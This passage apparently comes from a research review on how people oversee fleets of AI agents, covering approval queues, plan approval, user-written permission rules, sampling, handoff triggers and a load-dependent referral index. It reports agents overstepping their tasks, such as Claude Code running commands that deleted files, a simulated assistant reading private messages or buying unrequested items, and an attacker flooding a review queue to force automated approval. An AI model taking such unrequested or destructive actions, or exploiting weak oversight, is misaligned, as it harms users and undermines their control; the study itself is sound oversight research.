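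The researchers tried this on 11 ordinary-looking commands that did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code did the damage in ten cases and prompted the user in one. With YoloFS, Claude Code detected and reversed the damage in eight cases. It accepted the damage in the other three, including a deployment script that copied the source folder and then deleted the original, but a user could still have rejected the changes because they were in staging. On the 112 simple file tasks, YoloFS reduced user interactions from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used a sandbox and also needed 0.4.

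A program rather than a person answered the agents' requests in these tests, so the three remaining cases are safe only if a user would have spotted the problem in the final review. A missing source folder is hard to overlook in projects of 10 to 41 lines, but much easier to miss among hundreds of changed files.

Reviewing results also moves the queue to the end of the task, which is where it built up at the company that He and colleagues followed. If each of the 40 agents finishes one task an hour and each result takes five minutes to check, the team needs five reviewers, a third of the original number, provided five minutes is enough. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) suggests that software could help by tracking which requirements the agent has met and what it has assumed. It adds that such software may make mistakes, and a reviewer who relies on it has handed it part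 of the judgement.

Among the reports of damage where the outcome was known, 31 percent of cases were easy to repair, 29 percent took substantial effort, and 40 percent involved some permanent loss. Ordinary version control, the software programmers use to keep old copies of their code, is only a partial remedy. It ignores files outside the project and often the sensitive ones inside it, and an agent can delete the stored history. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that approval requests show whether an action can be undone, which would at least help people decide where to focus their attention.

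### Approving a plan

A person can also approve a whole plan once instead of approving each step. If each of the 40 agents presents one plan an hour and a plan takes two minutes to read, two reviewers can keep up.

Anthropic attributes the higher rejection rate for plans, 39 percent compared with 3 percent for single requests, to closer scrutiny. Plans do give users more information to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval methods, points out that most requests in current products show a raw command on a single line, which is about the least informative way to present them.

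But the gap could arise without any extra care, because a plan contains many steps. If a user objects to 3 percent of steps and a plan has 16 of them, the chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.97^16, or 39 percent. This assumes that objections to different steps are independent, which is probably not quite true. Users may also ask for plans mainly when a task is difficult or vague, and those plans are more likely to need changes. Anthropic could settle whether users take more care with plans by planting a dangerous step in some of them, as it did with single commands.

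A plan lets the reviewer see how actions combine. An agent might have permission to read a customer list and permission to send email, but not to email the list to a stranger. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this problem for individual requests, using an approval screen that shows how each new action relates to earlier ones and what they would do together. With a plan, the reviewer could catch the problem before the first step, if the plan mentions both actions.

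The plan also has to bind the agent. A laboratory system in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) does this by turning the plan into limits that software can enforce. Before a series of chemistry experiments, the agent presents a card listing the samples it may use, the objective, the method and the maximum number of injections into the instrument. A person approves the card once, and software then checks every submission against it without further human approval.

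Chemistry experiments suit this approach because their limits are short enough to write on a card. It is much harder to list in advance everything that a code change may and may not touch. Several participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed inside the folder they had permission to use but did more than anyone had asked.

### Rules that users write in advance

Many agents let users write rules that allow a whole class of actions, refuse it, or require the agent to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well such rules protect people who don't work in software. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were part of the task and 7 went beyond it, for example by reading private messages or buying an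 airport lounge pass.

One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on the ten that an AI model had escalated, which included all seven overreaching ones. The third group wrote four rules beforehand, for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

| | Person decides every action | AI model screens first | User-written rules |
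|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than having people decide on every action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than AI screening, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules did not reliably save time either, although the initial time spent writing them should matter less over a longer period.

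Participants mostly put off deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when asked later, they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. They had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. For private data, "never" would have blocked only overreaching actions, but 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". That choice was reasonable because they couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule.

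It's unclear why people with rules approved so many requests. They saw only the requests that their own rules sent them, so their approval rate isn't strictly comparable with the other groups'. But the table counts all seven overreaching actions for every participant, including those that a "never" rule blocked, and the rules group still did worse. The rarity of overreach doesn't explain the approvals either, because about half of the requests the rules group saw were for overreach, compared with 39 percent in the group that saw everything. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already taken care of safety, but the experiment didn't test that.

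The session was short and nothing real was at stake, so the experiment can't show how well either approach works after weeks of use. After the randomised phase ended, Yan also recruited some participants for the rules group only, though the result was similar without them.

Yan suggests helping users set narrower rules. For example, after a user approves several messages to the same person, the system could offer to allow messages to that person without asking, but keep asking about new recipients. For reversible actions, a short countdown could give the user time to cancel.

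Broad "allow" rules fail in the opposite way, by permitting too much. Some Claude Code users allow every command that starts with "python", which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing any command. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) found that researchers have proposed many permission systems that demand less of users, but that commercial agents largely fail to achieve this. Users must often choose between constant requests and an automated reviewer they can barely control.

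### Checking a random sample

A team can also let actions run and check a random sample afterwards. It can set the sample size to what its reviewers can handle, however many agents are running, so reviews don't pile up. Reviewers can take their time over each item because no agent is waiting for approval. But like any check made after the action, sampling is a poor safeguard against irreversible actions.

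Sampling is also a weak way to find rare problems. Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous and a reviewer checks 672 actions a day (84 an hour for eight hours). The day's sample has a 49 percent chance of containing at least one dangerous action. If the reviewer blocked only 13.6 percent of dangerous actions, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, the chance of catching at least one that day would be about 9 percent.

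A clean sample does little to rule out rare dangerous actions. Even if a perfect reviewer checks 3,000 actions and finds none that are dangerous, the true rate could still plausibly be one in a thousand. At 1,200 actions an hour, that would be nine or ten dangerous actions in a working day. Sampling is more useful for finding common faults, such as an agent regularly going beyond its task.

### The actions that are left

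These measures still leave people to deal with actions that cross a sandbox boundary, can't be undone, or fall outside a plan or rule. Several companies and governments want to reserve human approval for roughly this group. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation consulted the public on the security of AI agents, and *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, summarises the replies. Microsoft argued in its response that agents should escalate only higher-impact or uncertain actions. Perplexity and Anthropic identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and Anthropic described models that pause before high-impact actions. Singapore's governance framework for agents lists four occasions for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits the user has set.

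Fixed rules can pick out some of these actions, such as sending an email or deleting a remote database. But whether an action is uncertain or has a high impact often depends on the circumstances, so deciding that takes judgement. If software makes that judgement, the system has already moved to rung 4, even though people still decide everything that reaches them.

Irreversible actions may be only a small share of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 actions by the company's customers' agents, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Claude didn't know what happened after each action, however. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to undo, so the share could well be higher in other fields.

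Suppose the figure holds for the 40 agents and each takes 300 actions an hour, most of which never needed approval. Then 96 of the 12,000 actions each hour would be irreversible. Two reviewers could handle those at 30 seconds each. But an irreversible action probably deserves a longer look, and at five minutes each the team would need 12 reviewers, almost as many as it needed to check every request quickly.

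Some irreversible actions are trivial, and people can leave those out. The measures are no longer enough when:

irreversible, consequential actions per hour > number of reviewers × careful reviews per hour by each reviewer

A developer with one such agent would see two or three irreversible actions an hour and could check them all. But in a company with a growing fleet of agents, the number of actions keeps rising, while each measure cuts requests by a roughly fixed proportion. An 84 percent cut reduces requests about sixfold, and growth like Anthropic's would cancel that within months. Once the remaining consequential requests exceed what its reviewers can check, a company that won't slow its agents has to let some irreversible actions through unchecked or hand part of the checking to software.

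## Signals that trigger a handoff to automation

A company can hand part of its checking to software permanently, which is the current default in Claude Code, or only while people can't keep up. A temporary handoff needs a trigger, meaning an event or measurement that starts it, and a threshold the measurement must reach before the system switches. Most of the evidence about triggers comes from pilots, plant operators and students working in simulators.

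A badly chosen trigger hands review to automation too late, too often or in response to noise. The most likely error depends on what the trigger measures.

### Critical events

The simplest trigger is an event that designers have listed in advance. De Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, describe how this could work on a warship, whose crew has to identify every aircraft and vessel nearby. Most of their event triggers are distances. If an aircraft or vessel comes within a set range before the crew has identified it, or a missile comes within a set range before the crew has fired at it, the software deals with it and leaves the rest to the crew. This catches things people overlook, without requiring an estimate of how busy they are.

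In 2000, Moray, Inagaki and Itoh tested automation that took over when a fault left people too little time to respond. *Initiators and Triggering Conditions for Adaptive Automation in Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, a review of triggers for nuclear control rooms by Le Blanc and Oxstrand (2014), reports that this automation improved performance in severe accidents. They recommend event triggers for such emergencies, although they found little research on these triggers.

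An event trigger is not based on the operator's condition, so it can take work away from someone who is coping well, and it does not help someone who is struggling with an ordinary day's work.

### Measured performance

A performance trigger hands work to automation when the operator's results get worse. Many experiments measure this with a secondary task that people do alongside the main one. Someone who needs all their attention for the main task will probably do the secondary task badly, so the secondary task can reveal overload before the main one suffers. Kaber and Riley used such a trigger in 1999, and Le Blanc and Oxstrand report that people did better with it than under manual control, especially when the switch was mandatory rather than suggested.

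Better results than manual control are weak evidence for a trigger, because automation usually improves results whenever it is on. Comparing the trigger with fixed automation is a fairer test. Le Blanc and Oxstrand found two studies in which performance triggers did better than fixed automation.

The rule for handing over a task can matter as much as the measurement that triggers it. In *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, Montgomery (2001) had 17 students keep the water in two simulated reservoirs between set levels while they reset four gauges and responded to a warning light. The computer could take over the gauges. Overall results were best when a combined measure of performance on the reservoirs and gauges triggered the takeover, and the student decided when to take the gauges back. But this method relied heavily on automation, and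 students more often responded by accident to gauges the computer was already handling.

A second experiment compared a rule that switched as soon as performance crossed a threshold with a stricter rule that also required evidence that performance was continuing to change beyond it. The stricter rule gave better performance without the heavy reliance on automation, and there were signs of fewer accidental responses, but results on the secondary task were slightly worse. Waiting for a second piece of evidence seems to have filtered out some noise.

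Even a good performance trigger tends to switch late, since the system can't measure a decline until it has begun. The trigger also needs enough results. De Greef and Arciszewski found that important events on their simulated ship were too rare, and reaction times too variable, for either of their two performance measures to work alone. A reviewer of AI actions records an answer every minute or so, but the system usually doesn't know which answers were right.

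### Physiological signals

People who are only watching a screen still have a heartbeat and brain activity, so physiological triggers could suit jobs with few visible actions. The best-known version comes from work at NASA in the 1990s and uses an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. The system calculates an index:

engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

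Beta, alpha and theta are the strengths of brain waves in three frequency bands. Beta waves tend to be stronger in alert people, and the other two in relaxed or drowsy people.

Bailey and colleagues calculated this index over a sliding 20-second window and updated it every two seconds. When the index moved away from a student's own baseline, the system switched a joystick task between manual and automatic. Forty students took part, and the analysis covered 36 of them. Half worked with the brain-based trigger. Each of the others received the same schedule of switches as a partner in the first group, regardless of their own brain signals. This design, called a yoked control, tests whether the timing of the switches matters.

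The two groups did not differ significantly in joystick control, monitoring, resource management or workload. The trigger did seem to help people who tended to trust automation stay aware of their instruments. With only 36 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Earlier experiments by Freeman, Prinzel and colleagues had found better joystick control, and Le Blanc and Oxstrand rate the EEG index as one of the two methods that most consistently improved performance in the laboratory. *Closed-loop cognitive state control* also cites improvements from physiological triggers in more realistic tests of air traffic control and the supervision of uninhabited vehicles.

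The EEG results are hard to apply to reviewers for two reasons. The automatic periods in Bailey's experiment lasted ten seconds on average, which is shorter than a single 30-second review. The EEG systems also worked best when they handed the task back to people whose engagement had dropped. That makes sense for a joystick task, which keeps the hands and eyes busy, but a reviewer may have lost interest because of a long run of harmless requests, and more requests would hardly help.

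Le Blanc and Oxstrand describe a 2013 experiment by Lagu, Landry and Yoo in which a trigger based on heart rate variability, the variation in time between beats, led to better performance than one based on results. Vogl (2026), apparently discussing the same experiment in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, adds that the benefit differed between tasks and that the heart-rate trigger caused more switches. Unnecessary switches can add work because people have to keep track of them.

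Vogl's main objection is that a reading alone doesn't justify a handoff. The same reading may come from workload, stress, fatigue, surprise or a faulty sensor. Even if the diagnosis is correct, performance may not be about to suffer, and if it is, automation may not help. De Greef and Arciszewski make the related point that people can compensate for a heavier load by working harder, so the body shows strain while performance stays good. A trigger based on that strain would take work from someone who is managing it.

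Physiological triggers can also be late. *Detecting and Improving Human Cognitive State in Real-Time Using Data-Driven Adaptive Systems* (Kulkarni and Kuber, 2026) reviewed 27 systems that measured a person's state and responded to it. All of them detected the state after it had begun, and only three responded by changing the level of automation. In one study, people whose own state triggered the changes performed similarly to yoked controls, who got the same changes regardless of their state. Some of the reported benefit may therefore come from varying the task occasionally, regardless of timing.

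### Models of the operator

A system can also predict a person's load from the situation, without measuring the person. In the simplest version, designers decide beforehand which phases of a job will be hard and schedule more automation for those phases. Le Blanc and Oxstrand cite a 1999 study in which this schedule worked better than both manual control and a schedule that deliberately added automation when the load was low. Another study found that people's awareness of the situation dropped immediately after a switch, which is a drawback even when the prediction is right.

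De Greef and Arciszewski's model estimates workload from the number of contacts around the ship and how hard they are to interpret. To check the model, they gave 18 students three scenarios and asked them to rate their workload every 100 seconds.

| Scenario | Contacts within 38 nautical miles | Contacts with hostile behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Low load | 9 | 1 |
| Normal load | 19 | 7 |
| Overload | 34 | 16 |

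Ratings rose clearly from each scenario to the next, but this was an easy test because the busiest scenario had nearly four times as many contacts as the quietest. The result supports using the number of contacts as a rough guide to how busy people feel. It doesn't show at what number their decisions get worse.

In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose a similar model for people who review AI-generated security alerts on a submarine. The system would treat the load as high if, for example, the boat had more than 15 contacts around it or had made at least three manoeuvres in the past hour. The crew would not need to wear sensors. As load rose, software would handle more of the low-value alerts itself.

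A submarine's busiest moments may also be when an intrusion would do the most damage. Conklin and colleagues therefore track exposure to attack separately, and would escalate more alerts when exposure is high, even if the crew is busy. They describe their central idea, that such data can predict a decline in human review, as a hypothesis.

All these models share the weakness of treating everyone in the same situation alike, so they predict the switch at the same point for a rested expert and an exhausted beginner.

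### Hybrids

Because each signal has its own faults, several researchers have combined them. De Greef and Arciszewski added two performance measures to their count of contacts: reaction time to warnings, and the number of disagreements between the crew's picture of the situation and one the software kept in parallel. A growing number of disagreements suggested that the crew had fallen behind.

Eight members of the Dutch navy, four warfare officers and four assistants, tested the adaptive automation in scenarios of about 20 minutes. Performance was clearly better with adaptive automation, but workload and trust did not differ. In practice, the triggers relied mainly on performance and less on the model of load. The comparison was with a mode that never adapted, so we can't tell from the result how much combining the signals contributed.

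The evidence on combining signals is clearer in rehabilitation research. *Emotion- and Performance-in-the-Loop* cites a system by Novak and colleagues that adjusted the difficulty of arm exercises. The system was about 60 percent accurate with physiological measurements alone, and 82 to 89 percent accurate when the researchers added task performance and movement data. Physiological measurements may therefore be more useful as a supplement than as the sole trigger.

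Combining signals still involves a trade-off. Suppose each of two signals wrongly indicates overload 10 percent of the time and correctly detects real overload 80 percent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, requiring both signals reduces false switches to 1 percent but also reduces detection to 64 percent. But the errors may well be related. Vogl warns that several sensors can agree because the same disturbance affects them all.

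### The overall effect of adaptive automation

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies that compared adaptive systems with fixed automation or manual control. The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and positive values favour the adaptive system.

| Outcome | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
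| Trust | 0.40 | Not stated |
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |

An effect of 0.35 means the average person with the adaptive system did better than about 64 percent of the comparison group, if scores follow a normal distribution. Triggers based on the operator's state had the largest effects, followed by event triggers. Performance triggers had the smallest and least consistent effects. Johnson suggests that people may feel corrected when a performance trigger makes the automation take over after a small mistake.

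These averages are approximate, and the paper does not list the 35 studies or separate its figures by type of trigger. The comparison group mixes fixed automation with manual control, so part of the benefit may come simply from having automation. Johnson also included systems in which the user makes the switch. The review therefore gives fair support to flexible automation in general, but much weaker support to any particular trigger.

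### What people miss when they check a coding agent

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on signals from people who check AI work. In the study, 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. Each round contained one correct solution, one with a visible failure and one with a silent defect. The visible failure made the supplied tests fail and came with a comment that exposed the problem. The silent defect passed the tests but broke one of the task's requirements.

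In one task, for example, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants resolved the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. Between rounds, they saw the results of their first three solutions, and some said that learning of a failure had made them check more thoroughly. Practice may also have helped. The rate varied from 8 percent on the hardest task to 75 percent on the easiest, so the overall figures depend heavily on the choice of defects.

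In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained (79 percent), people rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A trigger that handed off review to automation whenever confidence was 3 or lower would have caught only the other nine. Confidence barely changed between rounds, even though people had seen their earlier results.

Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more informative. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. But comparing ratings between people did not show who had checked more. People also gave these ratings after finishing the task, so finding a bug may itself have made them feel more thorough.

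Sensor data were no better at distinguishing success from failure. Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures. Overall, people who resolved a defect moved their eyes less, with 147 fixations a minute compared with 167, but the difference was reversed among the 16 people who had one success and one failure. The watch data didn't reliably distinguish success from failure either, and the glasses' pulse readings were too noisy to use. These measures were averaged over whole tasks, which could have hidden brief changes, but the results don't support triggering a handoff on gaze or heart signals.

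This also casts doubt on sensors trained on self-reports. *A Systematic Review of Ground Truth Labeling and Prediction for Cognitive Workload* covers 75 studies of workload monitoring, about 28 percent of which relied on ratings people gave afterwards. People may find it easier to judge their workload than how well they are checking. But a model's accuracy in predicting how people say they feel doesn't show that it can detect missed errors.

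Time was the clearest signal. Tasks took 10.8 minutes on average when people resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, though part of that gap must be the time spent fixing the defect. People who resolved it also spent more of the task not typing (62 percent, compared with 43 percent), perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

The number of checks was a poor guide to how well people reviewed. In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, they did something beyond the compulsory tests. Their checks produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35 tasks, and in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant. Under a trigger based on visible activity, nearly all of these reviewers would have counted as attentive.

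Dissanayake and colleagues also found that people resolved a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks (50 percent) when it immediately followed a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 (9 percent) when one correct solution came in between. They suggest that the failure made people more careful for a short time, but they consider this tentative because the smaller group had only six people.

When the silent defect came before the visible failure in a round, people resolved 39 percent of the silent defects. If a boost in attention had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about that level, but it fell to 9 percent. Either one correct solution made people unusually trusting, or the small group gave a misleadingly low figure. A system that relaxed or tightened its checks after each visible failure would be relying on very weak evidence.

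### Triggers for a review queue

Each family of triggers has a plausible equivalent for people who approve AI actions. None of the studies described here used these equivalents to hand the checking of AI actions to automation, so the table shows how close the evidence comes to that use.

| Family | Signal in a review queue | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Critical event | Burst of irreversible actions | Analogy with ship defence and plant faults |
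| Performance | Seconds spent per approval | Dissanayake and colleagues measured time per task, but did not switch on it |
| Performance | Failure on planted test cases | Anthropic measured misses this way, but did not switch on them |
| Physiology | Heart or gaze signals | Dissanayake and colleagues found no reliable marker |
| Model | Backlog length | Queueing theory and analogy with counting contacts |
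| Model | Hours on shift | Anthropic found fewer blocks after 50 requests, for unclear reasons |
| Hybrid | Long backlog plus failed test cases | Analogy with the naval system |

A burst of irreversible actions is a poor reason to hand review to automation. Automation takes over in a plant emergency because the fault could do damage before the operator responds, but an agent can usually wait for permission. The natural response to a burst is to pause the agent or call a second reviewer. Claude Code's existing trigger similarly returns checking to the user after repeated blocks. Automatic handoff makes more sense when delay causes damage, for example when agents are repairing a service that has gone down.

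Backlog is easy to measure and directly reflects a shortage of review capacity. But requests arrive in bunches, so a simple limit can be reached by chance. Suppose the system hands off at 20 open requests, which is ten minutes of work at 30 seconds each. Under the textbook assumptions used earlier for waiting times, a reviewer who is busy 90 percent of the time would be at or above that limit about 12 percent of the time, despite keeping up on average. For a reviewer who is busy 70 percent of the time, the figure would be less than 0.1 percent.

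A backlog trigger also fails to detect a reviewer who clears the queue by approving everything. An attacker who can create requests might be able to force a handoff by flooding the queue. Conklin and colleagues raise the same concern about alert volume.

The system could use the time a reviewer takes to approve each request to detect careless reviewing, but a quick answer to a short, familiar command may be fine. It would need to compare each reviewer's time with their usual time on similar requests. Even then, a reviewer who knows the rule can wait a few seconds before clicking.

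Planted test cases measure whether the reviewer catches danger, which matters most, but results accumulate slowly. Suppose a team plants one dangerous-looking request in every 100, so a reviewer who answers 84 requests an hour sees about seven planted ones in an eight-hour day. Suppose also that a careful reviewer catches 80 percent of them and a tired one catches 40 percent. If four misses out of seven trigger a handoff, the tired reviewer triggers it on 71 percent of days and the careful one on only 3 percent, but detection takes most of the day. If a single miss is enough, the system reacts sooner, but the careful reviewer also triggers a handoff on 79 percent of days.

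Making one request in 20 a planted test would produce seven results in under two hours and take about 5 percent of the reviewer's time. This may be worthwhile, especially if the tests also serve as practice. A hybrid could plant more tests when the backlog grows or a shift gets long, and hand off to automation only if the reviewer starts to fail them.

Hours on shift are easy to record, and a fixed schedule makes the switch predictable, but it's hard to know where to set the limit. In Anthropic's study, the low figure came after 50 requests, which a reviewer handling 84 an hour would reach in about 36 minutes. A handoff at that point would leave people reviewing for only a small part of the day.

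All of these rules trigger a handoff when the reviewer declines, but a handoff improves safety only if the software is the better checker at that point. In Anthropic's study, the automated reviewer did far better than people even early in a session, so a rule that always chose the better checker would have handed off at the first request and never returned control. For clearly dangerous commands, this result favours a permanent handoff over an adaptive one.

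An adaptive trigger would be more useful where reviewers outperform the software when rested but not when tired. This may be true of actions whose harm depends on what the user wanted. To find out, a company would have to test the reviewers and the software on the same requests at different points in a shift.

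## Choosing which actions people still review

Software can decide some actions and escalate the rest to a person, which is rung 4 on the ladder of review, but the system then needs a rule for choosing which actions to escalate. Researchers call this problem learning to defer. The usual approach gives each case to either the software or the person, depending on which is more likely to be right. Most of this work treats the person's accuracy as fixed, but reviewers may become less accurate as the software escalates more actions.

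### Why a fixed threshold fails

The simplest rule is a risk threshold. Software estimates the chance that an action is dangerous and sends the action to a human reviewer if the estimate is above, say, 5 percent. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes a two-threshold version used by social media platforms. Software removes a post if its expected harm is above the upper threshold, leaves it up if the expected harm is below the lower one, and sends everything in between to a person.

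A threshold sets how risky an action must be to reach the reviewer, but not how many actions do. If agents propose ten times as many actions on the day of a software release, roughly ten times as many will cross the threshold. The reviewer then has less time for each, which makes each check less valuable, but the threshold stays the same. On a quiet day, the software still decides actions just below the threshold alone, even though the reviewer has time to check them.

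A team could move the threshold by hand, but it would need to know how far. That depends on how valuable it is to have a particular reviewer check a given action at their current workload.

### The referral index

Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) calculate this value, which they call the referral index, in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*. The index is the expected cost if software decides minus the expected cost if a person decides at the current load. When it is positive, sending the action to the person lowers the expected cost.

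Let p be the software's estimate of the chance that an action is dangerous. In the example below, a miss costs 12 and a false alarm costs 8, as in the researchers' experiment, and correct decisions cost nothing. If the software allows the action, the expected cost is 12p. If it blocks the action, the expected cost is 8(1 − p). It picks the cheaper option:

cost if software decides = the smaller of 12p and 8(1 − p)

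Allowing and blocking an action have the same expected loss at p = 40 percent, so the software allows actions below that point and blocks those above it. Its expected loss is highest there, at 4.8, because the choice between them is least clear.

A person's expected cost depends on the load w, the number of actions the person receives in a fixed period:

cost if a person decides = 12p × miss rate at load w + 8(1 − p) × false alarm rate at load w

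The full formula also has a fixed penalty for each referral, which this example sets to zero. Suppose a fresh reviewer catches 87 percent of dangerous actions and has a false alarm rate of 4.6 percent, while an overloaded one catches 70 percent and has a false alarm rate of 20 percent.

| Chance of danger | Cost, software | Cost, fresh reviewer | Cost, overloaded reviewer | Index, fresh | Index, overloaded |
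|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.80 | 0.84 | 2.40 | 3.96 | 2.40 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.70 | 0.17 | −1.10 |

The action with a 40 percent chance of danger is worth sending to either reviewer. The action with a 5 percent chance is barely worth sending to the fresh reviewer, and sending it to the overloaded one does harm. Nearly all of that harm comes from false alarms, because 95 percent of such actions are harmless and the overloaded reviewer blocks a fifth of the harmless ones.

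Setting the index to zero gives the range of actions that a person should review. This range runs from about 3 to 83 percent for the fresh reviewer and from 16 to 64 percent for the overloaded one. A threshold fixed at 5 percent therefore suits the fresh reviewer fairly well but sends the overloaded one many actions that the software should decide alone.

Overload may have a different effect in a queue of approval requests, where reviewers are more likely to approve by habit. In the extreme case of a reviewer who approves everything, the index is zero for any action the software would have allowed and negative for any action it would have blocked, so escalation does the most harm for the most dangerous actions. With a catch rate of 13.6 percent, as in Anthropic's test, and a false alarm rate of 3 percent, asking a person would be worthwhile only when the chance of danger is between about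 13 and 43 percent.

The result also depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss were a thousand times as bad, the software should block anything with more than a 0.1 percent chance of danger when it decides alone. Even the fresh reviewer would be worth asking only when the chance of danger is between about 0.005 and 0.7 percent. Above that range, the harm from the 13 percent of dangerous actions that the reviewer lets through would outweigh the work lost by blocking everything. Few teams could estimate such small probabilities well, and a risk score from 0 to 100 is not a probability until someone has checked it against outcomes.

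### Finding the right load

The index for each action depends on the load, and the load depends on how many actions the software sends. Kaza and colleagues handle this by trying every possible load on a batch of waiting actions:

1. Pick a load w and calculate the index of every action at that load.
2. Rank the actions and add up the w highest indices. The sum is the amount saved by sending those actions to the person.
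3. Repeat for every other load, and use the load with the largest saving, which is also the one with the lowest total cost.

Ranking is enough because, once the load is fixed, the total loss equals the loss if the software decided every action, minus the sum of the indices of the actions it sends to people. The first term is the same whichever actions it sends, so the total is lowest when it sends the actions with the highest indices.

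Suppose six actions are waiting, and their chances of being dangerous are 40, 40, 20, 5, 5 and 5 percent. Suppose also that the reviewer performs like the fresh reviewer above when checking up to two actions, and that performance then declines evenly to the overloaded rates at six.

| Actions sent | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Saving | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0 | 13.80 |
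| 1 | 87% | 5% | 3.96 | 9.84 |
| 2 | 87% | 5% | 7.91 | 5.89 |
| 3 | 83% | 8% | 8.58 | 5.22 |
| 4 | 79% | 12% | 6.99 | 6.81 |
| 5 | 74% | 16% | 4.76 | 9.04 |
| 6 | 70% | 20% | 1.90 | 11.90 |

The best choice is to send the two actions at 40 percent and the one at 20 percent. A fixed 5 percent threshold that included the borderline cases would send all six. That would cost more than twice as much and be not much better than having no reviewer.

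The third action has an index of 1.45, but sending it makes the reviewer worse at the first two, which reduces the gain from those two by 0.78. The net gain is only 0.67. An action can therefore have a positive index and still not be worth sending, which is why the method compares whole loads rather than judging actions one by one.

A team can use the method without a theory of how the person thinks, because it requires only the person's catch rate and false alarm rate at each load, which the team can measure. But the method assumes that at a given load the person judges every action equally well, including those that confuse the software. In Anthropic's test, people blocked a smaller share of the commands the software had missed than of the commands overall. If that is typical, the index overstates how much human review helps with the hardest actions.

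### The radar experiment

Kaza and colleagues tested the method on volunteers at a simulated radar screen. The volunteers clicked on each object to see details such as its speed, altitude and origin, then used a printed decision tree to classify it as hostile or non-hostile. Someone who followed the tree perfectly would catch 87 percent of hostile objects and have a false alarm rate of 4.6 percent. The fresh reviewer's rates above come from these figures.

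The first experiment measured how performance changed with load. Twenty-eight people worked through 24 two-minute rounds, with 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects in each round. The researchers excluded anyone who completed less than 55 percent of the tasks, which left 18 people. The remaining group probably performed better under load than people in general would, because the ten who were removed had completed the fewest tasks.

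The second experiment used 15 new people, 14 of whom had valid data. Software handled batches of 30 objects with a simpler decision tree that caught 81 percent of hostile objects and had an 18 percent false alarm rate. In half of the rounds, the referral index determined which objects went to the person and how many. In the other half, the person received seven objects chosen at random. Seven was the best fixed number for random referral. The index produced lower costs, and the difference was statistically very clear (t = 25.61 with 14 people).

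The high t-value shows that the advantage was consistent across participants, not that it was large. The software made most of the decisions in each batch, and these were presumably the same for every participant, which would have kept the variation between people small. With only 12 batches, it is also hard to tell how much the advantage would vary with other sets of objects.

Random referral is easy to beat, and the experiment did not include a fixed risk threshold. It therefore supports choosing actions by their index but doesn't show how much a team gains by adjusting to load. In the researchers' simulations, a rule that always sent the same number of tasks, but picked those with the highest indices, performed about as well as the full method, which suggests that this gain may be small. A steady quota may therefore be good enough when batches are similar, and it spares people the stress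 of a changing workload. The full method should have a larger advantage when some batches contain many more doubtful cases than others.

Participants rested between rounds, so the experiment measured the effect of time pressure rather than fatigue. When time ran out, the system classified the remaining objects at random, which accounted for most of an overloaded person's apparent errors. The researchers came close to the measured rates with a simple model in which a person follows the tree correctly for ten tasks and a coin flip settles the rest. With 15 tasks, this model gives a catch rate of 75 percent and a false alarm rate of 20 percent.

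A real review queue would not decide unanswered requests by coin flip. If they expired as refusals, the same model at a load of 15 would give a catch rate of 91 percent and a false alarm rate of 36 percent. If the software's own decision stood whenever the person ran out of time, sending too many actions would do little harm, as long as the person started with the most valuable ones and did not rush. A team that wants to use the index should therefore measure its reviewers under its own rule for unanswered requests.

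### A simulation with coding agents

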